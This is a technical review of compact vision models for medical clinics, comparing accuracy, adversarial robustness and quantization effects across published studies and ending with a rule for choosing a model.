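Swin, short for "shifted windows", reduces the number of comparisons between tokens. It starts with patches of 4 by 4 pixels, so a 224-pixel image gives 56 × 56 = 3,136 tokens. Comparing every token with every other would take about 9.8 million comparisons. Swin divides the grid into 64 windows of 7 by 7 tokens and compares tokens only within each window, which takes 64 × 49² = 153,664 comparisons. In the next block the windows shift by about half their width, so information can cross the old borders. Later stages merge neighbouring tokens,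 which leaves fewer to process. Doubling the image's height and width multiplies the number of comparisons by four in Swin and by almost sixteen in a plain ViT.

MobileViT uses convolutions to detect local features, such as edges and textures, and attention to connect distant regions. A convolution slides a small grid of weights over the image and reuses those weights at every position, so it needs few parameters. MobileViT divides the convolutions' output, called a feature map, into small patches and compares each position only with the same position in the other patches. On a map of 32 by 32 positions with patches of 2 by 2, that takes 4 × 256² = 262,144 comparisons instead of about a million.

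Maurya, Lohia and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient SqueezeViT*, shrank this design further for chest X-rays. Their SqueezeViT uses patches of 4 by 4, which cuts the comparisons in the example to 65,536. They report that the larger patches roughly halved the running time of the attention part with little loss of accuracy. They also use Fire modules, which come from an older compact CNN called SqueezeNet. A Fire module first halves the number of channels, the layers of numbers that make up a feature map. It then applies 1 × 1 and 3 × 3 filters side by side, and each set produces half of the output. With $C$ channels going in and coming out, an ordinary 3 × 3 convolution has $9C^2$ weights. The Fire module has

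$$0.5C^2 + 0.25C^2 + 2.25C^2 = 3C^2,$$

a third as many.

*CoMViT* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2025) is a general-purpose medical design with about 4.5 million parameters. It has seven blocks instead of twelve, tokens of 256 numbers, and an MLP that widens each token only to 512. Each block therefore has $8D^2$ weights instead of $12D^2$, and the seven blocks hold about 3.7 million. Two convolution layers with 7 × 7 filters produce the tokens, so neighbouring pixels influence each other before attention begins. CoMViT also stops each token from attending to itself and learns how sharply to concentrate attention. It bases its final answer on a weighted average of all the tokens instead of a class token.

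### What a smaller model costs in accuracy

Safdar and Saadeldin compare many of these designs on TissueMNIST, a set of microscope images from the MedMNIST benchmark collection. They label compute as FLOPs, but their values for DeiT match the MAC counts from the formula in the previous section, so the table lists them as MACs.

| Model | Parameters | MACs | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 5.7 million | 1.3 billion | 59.5% |
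| DeiT-Small | 22.0 million | 4.6 billion | 67.0% |
| DeiT-Base | 87.0 million | 17.5 billion | 66.9% |
| Swin-Tiny | 29.0 million | 4.5 billion | 71.7% |
| Swin-Base | 87.8 million | 15.4 billion | 68.5% |
| MedViT-Small (CNN and transformer) | 23.6 million | 4.9 billion | 73.1% |
| MedViT-Large | 45.8 million | 13.4 billion | 69.9% |
| CoMViT | 4.55 million | not given | 69.8% |
| ResNet-18 (CNN) | 11.7 million | 1.8 billion | 68.1% |
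| ResNet-50 (CNN) | 25.6 million | 4.1 billion | 68.0% |
| ResNet-152 (CNN) | 60.2 million | 11.3 billion | 67.5% |

In all four families with several sizes, the largest model does worse than a smaller one, sometimes only slightly. However, a plain ViT can be made too narrow, as DeiT-Tiny scores 7.5 points below DeiT-Small. CoMViT has fewer parameters than DeiT-Tiny but scores about ten points higher, so design matters as well as size. Some of that gap may come from training, because Safdar and Saadeldin trained CoMViT for 300 passes through the data with heavy image augmentation, while the figures for the other models appear to come from an earlier paper.

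Safdar and Saadeldin report that CoMViT averages 84.5% accuracy across all twelve MedMNIST datasets, compared with 82.1% for ResNet-50 and 85.1% for MedViT-Small. They say it needs 5 to 20 times fewer parameters and FLOPs than larger models but give no FLOP count for it. The count depends on how many tokens the convolutions produce. With 196 tokens, the seven blocks would need about 0.9 billion MACs, and with 784 they would need about 5.1 billion, more than DeiT-Small. A clinic would have to time CoMViT before assuming that it is fast.

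Maurya and colleagues did measure speed. They trained seven models from scratch on the NIH collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, which are labeled for 14 findings. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen image with the disease higher than a randomly chosen image without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The averages below are calculated from their scores for each finding.

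| Model | Parameters | MACs | CPU latency | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (CNN) | 11.69 million | 1.81 billion | 27.5 ms | 0.74 |
| DenseNet-121 (CNN) | 7.98 million | 2.83 billion | 37.5 ms | 0.74 |
| MobileNetV2 (CNN) | 3.5 million | 0.3 billion | 6.5 ms | 0.70 |
| SqueezeNet (CNN) | 1.25 million | 0.83 billion | 4 ms | 0.73 |
| MobileViT | 0.95 million | 0.2 billion | 11 ms | 0.69 |
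| SqueezeViT | 0.54 million | 0.37 billion | 6 ms | 0.73 |

MobileViT needs the fewest MACs but takes almost three times as long to run as SqueezeNet, which needs four times as many MACs. SqueezeViT is both faster and more accurate than MobileViT, but it barely improves on SqueezeNet. SqueezeNet is even slightly ahead on CheXpert, a second X-ray collection (AUROC 0.76 to 0.75). When Maurya and colleagues removed SqueezeViT's attention block, its average AUROC fell only from 0.733 to 0.722 on the NIH images and from 0.751 to 0.732 on CheXpert. A clinic with a very slow computer should therefore include a small CNN in its comparison, even if it is looking for a transformer.

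### When the simplest network resisted best

Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, tested five CNNs and no transformers. One was CBR-LargeT, a plain stack of five convolution layers. The other four, with 8, 20, 32 and 50 layers, were ResNets, which have shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the next layers. They trained each network from scratch ten times on each of three tasks: recognising pneumonia on chest X-rays, melanoma on skin images, and three conditions on retinal scans. They ran white-box attacks, including PGD with 20 steps, on about 150 test images per class.

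The table gives average accuracies at the budgets where the networks differed most. Rodriguez and colleagues do not state the pixel scale of these budgets, but the numbers are probably grey levels out of 255, because on a scale from 0 to 1 a budget of 1 would let the attacker replace the whole image.

| Network | X-ray, clean | X-ray, PGD (1) | Skin, clean | Skin, PGD (0.1) | Retina, PGD (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
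| CBR-LargeT | 96.43% | 88.37% | 96.40% | 92.63% | 78.35% |
| ResNet-8 | 97.43% | 15.07% | 95.53% | 53.30% | 55.85% |
| ResNet-20 | 97.46% | 7.10% | 95.03% | 38.17% | 35.23% |
| ResNet-32 | 97.41% | 0.43% | 95.07% | 41.83% | 37.98% |
| ResNet-50 | 96.90% | 0.83% | 95.20% | 43.63% | 36.13% |

On X-rays, CBR-LargeT and ResNet-50 are almost equally accurate on clean images, but a PGD attack barely affects one and defeats the other. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that a clinic without the expertise to defend a model should choose the smallest model that performs adequately.

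The results support a narrower conclusion, because the large gap is between CBR-LargeT and every ResNet, including the 8-layer one. Among the ResNets, the 8-layer network does best, but the three deeper ones show no steady trend on skin or retinal images. CBR-LargeT is also shallow but not small. It has five layers of 7 × 7 filters, and the number of filters doubles with each layer, from 32 to 512, which gives about 8.5 million weights. The standard ResNet-20 and ResNet-32 have fewer than half a million weights each. If Rodriguez and colleagues used those versions, their "simplest" network had many times more weights than two of the networks it beat.

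The size of the attack also matters because an ordinary photograph file stores whole grey levels, so a change of a tenth of a level disappears when the attacker saves the file. If the budgets are in grey levels, the skin attack would work only for someone who can alter the pixel values inside the software. The X-ray attack, at one full level, would survive saving.

CBR-LargeT's score may also partly reflect gradient masking. On X-rays it kept 88.83% under FGSM and 88.37% under PGD, so PGD's 20 steps did hardly more damage than FGSM's single step. A small perturbation budget could explain that, but a black-box attack or a random search would have been a useful check. On the retinal scans, the four ResNets have exactly the same average clean accuracies as on the skin images, probably because of a copying error, so the claim that all five networks started out equal is less certain for those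 scans.

Rodriguez and colleagues repeated the test on the four ResNets after training them on attacked images (adversarial training). They did not report results for CBR-LargeT. Each cell shows clean accuracy, then accuracy under PGD, with the budget in the heading.

| Network | X-ray (10) | Skin (1) | Retina (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-8 | 94.01% / 82.14% | 88.14% / 82.37% | 78.12% / 47.28% |
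| ResNet-20 | 88.27% / 74.05% | 89.56% / 74.49% | 71.01% / 62.56% |
| ResNet-32 | 84.92% / 72.96% | 88.02% / 80.01% | 62.77% / 57.06% |
| ResNet-50 | 89.90% / 61.11% | 89.64% / 74.92% | 88.67% / 67.95% |

ResNet-8 is the most robust network on X-rays and skin images but the least robust on retinal scans, where ResNet-50 leads. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the network with the highest clean accuracy after adversarial training will usually be the most robust. This holds for X-rays and retinal scans but not for skin images. Even on retinal scans, clean accuracy does not predict the full ranking, because ResNet-8 has the second-highest clean accuracy and the lowest robust accuracy.

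### Larger models and changes that ignore the gradient

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They tested 36 published models on ImageNet photographs and measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after the change. For a model with $x$ parameters, the best-fitting line is

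$$\text{attack success rate (\%)} = 141.18 - 13.39\,\log_{10}(x).$$

Each tenfold increase in parameters lowers the rate by about 13 percentage points, so going from ViT-Base (86 million parameters) to ViT-Small (22 million) would raise it from about 35% to 43%.

Zimmerli and colleagues changed colour, contrast and brightness at random, covered images with semi-transparent geometric patterns and manipulated them with other objects. They also used standard collections of blurred or noisy photographs and of artistic renditions. They call these black-box attacks, but the changes do not adapt to the model under test, and most resemble the ordinary changes a clinic might see. None of the attacks uses a gradient, and Zimmerli and colleagues say that someone still has to check whether the trend holds for attacks that do.

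The line also leaves out many other differences between models. Large models tend to train on more images, so a second equation accounts for the number of training images. The effect of size barely changed, at 12.5 points per tenfold increase in parameters, but the equation does not adjust for image quality, architecture or training method. Swinv2-L, with 198 million parameters, has an attack success rate of 16.8%, while the line predicts about 30% for that size. That gap is as large as the benefit of ten times more parameters. The smallest of the 36 models has 20 million parameters, so the line cannot predict how a 4.5-million-parameter CoMViT or a SqueezeViT would perform under attack.

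Maurya and colleagues trained X-ray classifiers with half a million to twelve million parameters to separate normal from abnormal images in the NIH collection, then tested them on CheXpert, which comes from a different hospital. Model size did not predict how much performance dropped. Compared with models trained on CheXpert itself, AUROC fell by 0.079 for SqueezeViT, the smallest model, and by 0.087 for ResNet-18, the largest. SqueezeNet lost the least (0.073) and ShuffleNet, a CNN with 7.39 million parameters, lost the most (0.150). The two collections may also label images differently, which would lower every score.

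Noise and blur may reduce performance less than a change of hospital does. In *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging*, Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero (2026) tested four compact models on seven MedMNIST datasets. Their ZACH-ViT has no position markers or class token and averages its patch tokens at the end, so shuffling the patches would not change its answer. They compared it with Minimal-ViT, a conventional small transformer, and with TransMIL and ABMIL, two networks designed to combine evidence from many image pieces. All four models have fewer than a million parameters, and each was trained on only 50 images per class.

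The ordinary changes were noise, blur, altered brightness and contrast, JPEG compression and blanked-out areas, each at three strengths. For the deliberate attacks, Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero averaged the results over attack limits of 1, 2, 4 and 8 grey levels, with ten steps for PGD. The table shows what share of its clean score each model kept on average.

| Model | Ordinary changes | FGSM | PGD |
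|---|---|---|---|
| ZACH-ViT | 92% | 23% | 18% |
| ABMIL | 96% | 31% | 30% |

A clinic should compare the scores that remain after the images are changed rather than the percentage each model keeps. ABMIL does better in every column, but it often started from a lower score. On blood-cell images, its clean macro-F1 (a score from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms and weights all classes equally) was 0.232, while ZACH-ViT's was 0.597. After the ordinary changes, ABMIL scored 0.214 and ZACH-ViT 0.559.

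On average across the seven datasets, ZACH-ViT ranked first on clean images, under ordinary image changes and under FGSM attacks, and second to ABMIL under PGD attacks. But Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero decline to call it broadly robust to attacks. On pneumonia X-rays, its AUROC fell from 0.813 to 0.775 with ordinary changes and to 0.231 under PGD, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Their text and results table also give different best models under FGSM for two of the datasets, so the close rankings deserve little weight. All four models are tiny, so the study doesn't show whether a larger one would have done better.

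### Are transformers harder to fool than CNNs?

If architecture matters more than size, choosing a transformer might be enough to protect a clinic. The strongest medical evidence for this comes from Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*. They trained a ViT and two CNNs to tell apart three types of kidney cancer on tissue slides from 897 patients, then tested them on 249 patients from another hospital. The CNNs were ResNet-50 and BiT, a related design with more parameters and more pretraining images. The ViT and ResNet-50 performed equally well on clean slides, with AUROCs of 0.958 and 0.960.

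The attack success rates for PGD, on 450 image tiles, were as follows.

| Budget | ResNet-50 | BiT | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00025 | 14.4% | 16.2% | 2.2% |
| 0.00075 | 34.7% | 33.8% | 7.3% |
| 0.0015 | 50.2% | 45.6% | 14.4% |
| 0.1 | 64.0% | 63.3% | 60.9% |

At the three small budgets, PGD fooled ResNet-50 between 3.5 and 6.5 times as often as the ViT. The ViT's advantage is real but smaller than the "orders of magnitude" in the paper's summary. Gradient masking is unlikely to explain all of it, because the ViT also did better against Square, a black-box attack that tries random coloured squares and needs no gradient. At a budget of 0.0015, Square fooled ResNet-50 on 24.0% of tiles and the ViT on 3.1%.

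At a budget of 0.1, the advantage almost disappears. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues consider that budget less relevant because a person might notice the change. If pixels run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.0015 is about 0.4 of a grey level, and saving the tile as an ordinary image would erase a change that small. But the table has no results between one full grey level (about 0.004) and 0.1, a range in which an attack could survive saving and still be invisible.

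The success rates at 0.1 are also surprisingly low. Twenty steps of PGD at 0.02 made the medical CNNs described in the first section misclassify every image. Either the attack here stopped too early, or tiles that the models already misclassified count as failed attacks.

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues found that the ViT's gradients were consistently smaller than the ResNet's. This fits the pattern in the table, since tiny changes to the pixels change the output less when the gradient is small. An attack that is allowed to make larger changes to the pixels can make up for the smaller gradient.

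Other attacks do serious damage to medical ViTs. In *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?*, Shams, Islam and colleagues (2025) attacked the list of numbers a ViT computes just before it classifies an image. They changed the pixels of a retinal photograph step by step until this list resembled that of a photograph with a different diagnosis. With a budget of 0.02, accuracy at grading diabetic eye disease fell from 81.3% to 6.0%. The model's tokens were 384 numbers long, as in ViT-Small, so its modest size did not protect it. They did not attack a CNN in the same way, so the result shows that ViTs can be fooled but not that CNNs are safer.

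Research outside medicine is also divided. *Security in Transformer Visual Trackers* cites work finding that ViTs lose their advantage over CNNs when both receive the same training. *AMGAA* says the question is still controversial and cites an attack called Patch-Fool, which concentrates its changes on a few important patches and can make ViTs more vulnerable than CNNs.

### Why the studies disagree about size

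The type of attack probably explains most of the conflict. Zimmerli and colleagues included four sizes of DINOv2, a family of ViTs all trained on the same 142 million selected images, and found that the larger versions were more robust. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) reports that the Small version held up better than Base and Large against 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255. Architecture and pretraining cannot explain the reversal, because both studies used the same family.

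The comparison is imperfect because the PGD test involved finding defects in manufactured objects by comparing them with four normal examples, and the models already had a defence. The smallest version was also the best choice for that task without an attack. The paper suggests that larger models amplify small changes as they pass through more layers. That could apply to the Large version, which has 24 blocks, but it wouldn't explain a difference between Small and Base, which both have 12.

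The training method also changes how models of different sizes rank in robustness. Ordinary training doesn't expose a network to attacks, so there is no particular reason to expect extra parameters to make it more robust. Adversarial training poses a harder problem, which a larger network may have more capacity to solve. Zimmerli and colleagues cite research on adversarially trained CNNs in which white-box robustness rose with both model size and the amount of training data. When Rodriguez and colleagues ran PGD attacks on retinal scan models, ResNet-50 did worse than ResNet-8 before adversarial training and better after it.

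In the pathology study, adversarial training also removed much of the difference between architectures. At a perturbation budget of 0.0015, it raised the AUROC on kidney cancer from 0.429 to 0.932 for ResNet-50 and from 0.827 to 0.906 for the ViT, so ResNet-50 then scored higher.

Task difficulty may matter, but no study isolates its effect. The retinal task on which ResNet-50 won had four classes and 84,495 images, while the X-ray task had two classes and 5,863 images, so the larger network may have benefited from the extra data as much as from the harder problem. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues provide a clearer hint. The attack budget that reduced ResNet-50's AUROC to 0.429 on kidney cancer reduced it from 0.782 to 0.000 on a harder task, separating two types of stomach cancer. When a model's predictions on clean images are often uncertain, a smaller perturbation is probably enough to change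 them.

The evidence on pretraining is the most limited. Rodriguez and colleagues trained from scratch, while all the models in the ImageNet study were pretrained on at least 1.2 million photographs. The results for DINOv2 suggest that pretraining on well-chosen images helps a model cope with ordinary changes, but they provide little evidence about gradient attacks. BiT's extra pretraining did not make it consistently safer than ResNet-50. PGD at 0.0015 fooled BiT slightly less often than ResNet-50, but AutoAttack, a combination of several strong attacks, fooled it more often (56.9% of tiles compared with 48.7%).

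None of these studies takes one family of ViTs, trains several sizes in the same way on medical images, and attacks them all with PGD over a range of realistic budgets. Until someone does, the number of parameters is not a useful guide to whether a model is more or less secure.

### A rule for choosing

The advice of Rodriguez and colleagues, to take the smallest model that performs adequately, is still sensible for a clinic with little computing power. The reason is cost, since a small model is cheaper to run and often just as accurate. The clinic can apply the rule in this order:

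1. List the models that meet the memory and latency limits on the clinic's own machine. Include at least one small CNN, a plain ViT-Small and, if the software supports it, a compact medical design. Leave out any model that has only a MAC count to show that it is fast.
2. Fine-tune them in the same way and compare clean accuracy on local images. With 500 test images and an accuracy of about 95%, the margin of error is roughly two points either way, so treat smaller differences as ties unless a direct comparison on the same images shows otherwise.
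3. Test the remaining models on the ordinary changes the clinic expects, preferably with real images from another scanner or laboratory. Drop any model that falls clearly behind, and compare the final scores, not the percentage retained.
4. Take the smallest model that is left. If two are about the same size, take the faster one.
5. If outsiders supply the images or have money at stake in the answers, attack the finalists before making the choice, using the same budgets for all of them and at least one budget of a full grey level or more. If the clinic plans to use adversarial training, keep a larger model among the finalists and compare them again after that training, because the ranking may change.

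## Lowering numerical precision

Quantization stores and processes a model's numbers with fewer bits, most often 8 (INT8) instead of 32 (FP32). A clinic will usually try it before other kinds of compression because it needs little or no retraining and cuts the model file to about a quarter of its size. It doesn't change the architecture or the number of MACs. Its effects on speed and resistance to attack are harder to predict.

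### From 32 bits to 8 and back

A signed 8-bit integer has 256 possible values, from −128 to 127. To fit floating-point numbers into them, the software chooses a scale $S$, which is the distance between neighbouring levels, and a zero-point $Z$, which is the integer that stands for zero. If the numbers run from $x_{\min}$ to $x_{\max}$, then

$$S = \frac{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}{255}, \qquad Z = \mathrm{round}\left(-128 - \frac{x_{\min}}{S}\right).$$

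The software converts a number $x$ to an integer $x_q$, and back to an approximate number $\tilde{x}$, as follows:

$$x_q = \mathrm{clip}\left(\mathrm{round}\left(\frac{x}{S}\right) + Z,\ -128,\ 127\right), \qquad \tilde{x} = S\,(x_q - Z).$$

Suppose a layer's outputs run from −1.0 to 4.1. The scale is 5.1 / 255 = 0.02 and the zero-point is −128 + 50 = −78. Dividing 1.237 by the scale gives 61.85, which rounds to 62, and adding the zero-point gives −16. Converting back gives 0.02 × (−16 + 78) = 1.24, an error of 0.003. Rounding never causes an error of more than half a step, here 0.01. Numbers outside the range can have larger errors. An output of 5.0 would need the integer 172, but the largest signed 8-bit integer is 127, so the software stores 127, which converts back to 4.1.

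One extreme value can reduce the precision of all the others. If a single output reaches 50, the scale rises to 0.2 and 1.237 becomes 1.2. The ordinary outputs, between −1.0 and 4.1, then share about 26 of the 256 levels.

The software can limit this damage by using several scales. Saha and Xu distinguish layer-wise quantization, where a whole layer shares one scale, from channel-wise quantization, where each channel has its own. Channel-wise scales are easy to use for weights but awkward for activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes for each image. The processor adds products from different channels, and it can do so directly only if those products share a scale.

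### Choosing the scales before, during or after training

The weights do not change after training, so the software can compute their scales once. Activations differ from image to image, and three methods of setting their scales are common.

Post-training quantization lowers a model's numerical precision without retraining it, and can be dynamic or static. Dynamic quantization measures the range of the activations while the model runs. It needs no calibration images and adapts to each new image, but the measuring takes time at every layer. Static quantization fixes the ranges in advance by running a set of calibration images through the model. This saves time when the model is in use, but an unusual image may produce activations outside the fixed ranges. A clinic should therefore calibrate with images from its own scanner or laboratory.

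Quantization-aware training simulates rounding during training so that the weights adapt to it. It usually preserves accuracy better than quantizing after training, but it requires labelled images and a GPU, and the resulting model may still perform worse than a 16-bit one. In *Lightweight Image Classification of Raptor Species for Edge Devices* (2026), static quantization reduced a small CNN's accuracy to 84.75%. Quantization-aware training brought it to 88.95%, but the model was still less accurate than the 16-bit version. It was also slower, because NVIDIA's software could not merge all the added rounding steps with the neighbouring operations.

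16-bit floating point (FP16) is the cautious choice if halving the file size is enough. *Quantized Edge Inference of a Self-Supervised SAR-Optical Encoder on Commodity x86 Hardware* (2026) reports identical accuracy for FP16 and 32-bit floating point (FP32) on satellite images, but FP16 was no faster on three ordinary processors. On the same processors, 8-bit integers (INT8) ran 1.27 to 1.53 times faster than FP32 and changed accuracy by less than the variation between training runs.

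### Why ViTs lose more accuracy than CNNs

Rounding to evenly spaced levels works well when the numbers fill their range evenly, but in a ViT they often don't. The problem starts at LayerNorm, the step that rescales the numbers in each token. In *FQ-ViT*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) measured the range of each channel entering the last LayerNorm of Swin-B. The widest channel had a range of 622.5 and the median channel 15.5, compared with 21.6 and 4.2 at the same depth in ResNet-152, a CNN. If one scale must cover the widest channel, the median channel gets about 50 levels in the CNN but only six in Swin-B.

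CNNs usually rescale activations with constants fixed during training, so software can merge this step into the preceding layer. Vision transformers use LayerNorm, which has to remain a separate step because it computes a new mean and variance for every token.

Softmax produces a different imbalance. The attention weights it outputs lie between 0 and 1, but most are tiny. With 197 tokens, the average weight is 1/197, or about 0.005. The levels in 8-bit rounding are about 0.004 apart, so weights below 0.002 round to zero. Lin and colleagues found that 98.8% of the attention weights in ViT-Large were below 1/16, a range where 4-bit rounding has almost no levels.

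GELU, the function between the two layers of the MLP, leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps negative ones to a narrow band just below zero. If the quantization levels are evenly spaced and extend to the largest positive number, few of them fall within that band. *Model Quantization and Hardware Acceleration for Vision Transformers* (2024) describes how an earlier method, PTQ4ViT, addresses this by dividing the values into two ranges, each with its own scale.

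*Quantizable Transformers* (2023) traces many of the extreme activations to attention heads that learn to contribute almost nothing. Softmax weights must sum to one, so a head cannot set all its weights to zero. It can instead put nearly all its weight on a token that contributes almost nothing, but pushing the other weights towards zero requires very large differences between the softmax inputs. LayerNorm shrinks large values before they reach softmax, so earlier layers have to produce even larger ones. The extremes do not always appear in the same channels, so *ADFQ-ViT* (2024) gives each image patch its own scale.

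Lin and colleagues measured how much accuracy vision transformers lose on ImageNet when their numerical precision is lowered. The basic method in the table converts every operation to 8 bits and uses the smallest and largest values to set each range.

| Model | FP32 | Plain 8-bit | FQ-ViT, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 72.21% | 70.94% | 71.61% |
| DeiT-Base | 81.85% | 78.02% | 81.20% |
| ViT-Base | 84.53% | 23.64% | 83.31% |
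| ViT-Large | 85.81% | 3.37% | 85.03% |
| Swin-Tiny | 81.35% | 64.38% | 80.51% |

DeiT-Base and ViT-Base have the same dimensions, so the difference between 78% and 24% must come largely from how their developers trained them. FQ-ViT recovers most of the loss with two changes. It multiplies the scale of each channel entering LayerNorm by 1, 2, 4 or 8, which a processor can do quickly by shifting bits. It also stores attention weights on a logarithmic scale, with levels of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. An attention weight of 0.01 would round to zero with 16 evenly spaced levels, but on this scale it rounds to 1/128, or about 0.008.

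Many tools avoid the problem by leaving the difficult operations in floating point, so a buyer cannot tell from the label "INT8" how much of a model uses 8 bits. *Bimanual Manipulation Within an 8 GB Budget* (2026) describes a robot controller that combines a CNN with a transformer. NVIDIA's converter produced an "INT8" version of the controller in which none of the 145 transformer layers used INT8.

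The calibration method can matter as much as the choice of layers. In *Is INT8 Portable?*, Shin (2026) lowered the precision of DETR, an object detector with a CNN followed by a transformer. Its detection score fell from 0.421 to 0.240, and keeping 36 attention operations in floating point recovered only 0.004. Converting the CNN alone reduced the score by 36.9% with one tool, which set each range by the largest value in 100 calibration images. With a second tool, which averaged the extremes over the images, the score did not fall when almost the same part of the network was converted. The test sets differed in size, but Shin argues convincingly that this could not explain such a large gap.

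### What happens at four bits

Four bits allow only 16 levels, spaced 17 times as far apart as with eight bits. In *Understanding vision transformer quantization robustness through the lens of out-of-distribution detection*, Kuang and Wong (2026) tested how much performance four small ViTs lose at lower precision. The models had the same architecture and differed only in training. They quantized the models with RepQ-ViT, a strong post-training method designed for ViTs, and averaged the results of three runs.

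| Model | Training photographs | FP32 | 8-bit | 6-bit | 4-bit | Drop at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT3-Small | ImageNet-22k, then 1k | 82.7% | 82.6% | 81.4% | 65.3% | 17.4 points |
| ViT-Small | ImageNet-22k, then 1k | 81.3% | 81.2% | 80.3% | 64.8% | 16.5 points |
| DeiT3-Small | ImageNet-1k only | 81.3% | 81.2% | 80.1% | 66.9% | 14.4 points |
| DeiT-Small | ImageNet-1k only | 79.8% | 79.7% | 78.8% | 67.9% | 11.9 points |

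The model with the lowest accuracy in FP32 had the highest at four bits, so a clinic can't rely on FP32 accuracy to choose a model it will run at four bits. Using four bits for the weights and eight for the activations limited the drop in accuracy to between 5 and 9 points.

Kuang and Wong also tested whether the models could detect unfamiliar photographs, which matters if a clinic plans to send low-confidence cases to a doctor. They ranked images by the model's confidence and scored how well low confidence picked out photographs from other collections. The score runs from 0 to 100, and guessing gives about 17.5. Going from FP32 to four bits lowered the score by 15.0 points for ViT and 19.2 for DeiT3 when the models were pretrained on ImageNet-22k, and by 9.5 and 12.0 points when they were trained only on ImageNet-1k.

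They suggest that large-scale pretraining makes 4-bit models worse at this task and that varied image augmentation may help. The evidence about pretraining is limited because the DeiT3 versions also differed in augmentation and the ViT versions in total training time. Tests on ordinary images can miss the problem. ViT-Small assigned the most reliable probabilities of the four models on familiar photographs at every precision, but its ability to detect unfamiliar ones fell sharply at lower precision.

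Storing ViT-Small's weights at four bits instead of eight reduces their size from about 21 megabytes to 11. This saving matters little to a clinic, because almost any computer that can run the model has room for the larger file.

### Why a smaller file need not run faster

File size depends on how the software stores the weights, while speed depends on how the processor computes with them. Fast INT8 arithmetic needs a single instruction that multiplies several pairs of 8-bit integers and adds the products. Shin ran the same ResNet-50 with the same software on four processors, two of which have such an instruction.

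| Processor | Fast 8-bit instruction | FP32 | INT8 | Effect of INT8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi 5 | yes | 145.0 ms | 79.1 ms | 1.83 times faster |
| Jetson AGX Orin (its CPU) | yes | 38.5 ms | 18.2 ms | 2.11 times faster |
| Intel Core i9-10900K | no | 9.3 ms | 16.3 ms | 1.76 times slower |
| Cortex-A53 (i.MX8M Nano board) | no | 680.2 ms | 1,123.0 ms | 1.65 times slower |

Without the instruction, converting numbers between formats takes more time than the integer arithmetic saves. An older desktop, even an otherwise fast one, can therefore run an INT8 model more slowly than the original.

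The effects of INT8 also vary among ViTs. *Beyond Similarity Entropy* (2026) reports that on a newer Intel i9, INT8 raised the throughput of ViT-Base from 15.0 to 34.8 images a second and that of DeiT-Base from 20.6 to 28.1. Peak memory for ViT-Base fell by only about a quarter, from 729 to 537 megabytes. *Rethinking Small VLM Quantization* (2026) reports that on two Jetson boards, INT8 instead made the image-reading parts of five vision-language models between 1.15 and 4.66 times slower. The INT8 version of the robot controller mentioned above had a file only 0.9% smaller than the FP16 version's but ran 28% faster, because the CNN part that did change to INT8 took up most of the running time.

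An INT8 model can also produce different predictions on different machines. Shin compared predictions for 1,000 images between pairs of devices and found that the FP32 predictions matched on every image for every pair tested. The INT8 predictions matched on every image only when both devices ran the same integer routines. Otherwise they differed on 35 to 42 images, although overall accuracy hardly changed. The integer products and sums are exact, but each routine rounds slightly differently when it rescales the totals for the next layer. A clinic that replaces its computer should repeat its tests, even if it copies the same model file.

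Some conversions fail without an error message. One Qualcomm chip did not apply the scales in the file Shin supplied, and accuracy fell from 75% to 0.5% while the model appeared to run normally. Qualcomm's own conversion tool raised accuracy back to 73.5%. Testing the converted model on a few hundred labelled images is enough to detect a drop that large.

### The malaria audit

In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*, Hasan, Alghamdi and Nayeem (2026) tested quantization on a task that suits small clinics, finding malaria parasites in microscope images. They used 27,558 images of single red blood cells, half of them infected, and set aside 15% (about 4,130) for testing. They compared Swin-Tiny with ViT-Tiny and MobileNetV3, a small CNN, and used dynamic quantization in PyTorch. They timed the models on a four-core CPU with 8 gigabytes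 of memory.

| Model | File size | MACs | Latency | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-Tiny, FP32 | 110.14 MB | 4.508 billion | 104.15 ms | 98.01% |
| Swin-Tiny, INT8 | 27.89 MB | 4.508 billion | 103.46 ms | 98.04% or 97.90% |
| MobileNetV3, FP32 | 6.21 MB | 0.058 billion | 11.69 ms | 96.26% |
| MobileNetV3, "INT8" | 6.21 MB | 0.058 billion | 11.06 ms | 96.26% |

Dynamic quantization made Swin-Tiny's file 3.9 times smaller but sped up the model by less than 1%. The method measures value ranges during each run and converts results back to floating point after each 8-bit layer, which may have used up the time saved. Hasan and colleagues don't name the processor model, so it may also have lacked the fast instruction for 8-bit arithmetic.

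The INT8 conversion hardly changed MobileNetV3 because it applied only to linear layers. These make up most of a transformer, but MobileNetV3 consists almost entirely of convolutions. A full INT8 version would take up about 1.6 megabytes. The model labelled "INT8" is practically the FP32 model, so its results can't be used to judge how quantization affects CNNs.

The paper reports the quantized Swin-Tiny's accuracy as 97.90% in the text (a loss of 0.11 points) and 98.04% in the results table (a gain of 0.03 points). The two figures differ by about six test images, well within the margin of error, and both support the claim that INT8 barely affected clean accuracy.

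The peak memory use of 0.01 megabytes that Hasan and colleagues report for inference is too low and could mislead a buyer. They conclude from it that the model cannot run out of memory on small devices. They measured it with tracemalloc, which tracks memory allocated through Python, but PyTorch stores images, weights and intermediate results in memory that tracemalloc does not track. A single colour image of 224 by 224 pixels in FP32 takes up 0.6 megabytes, 60 times the reported peak for the whole model.

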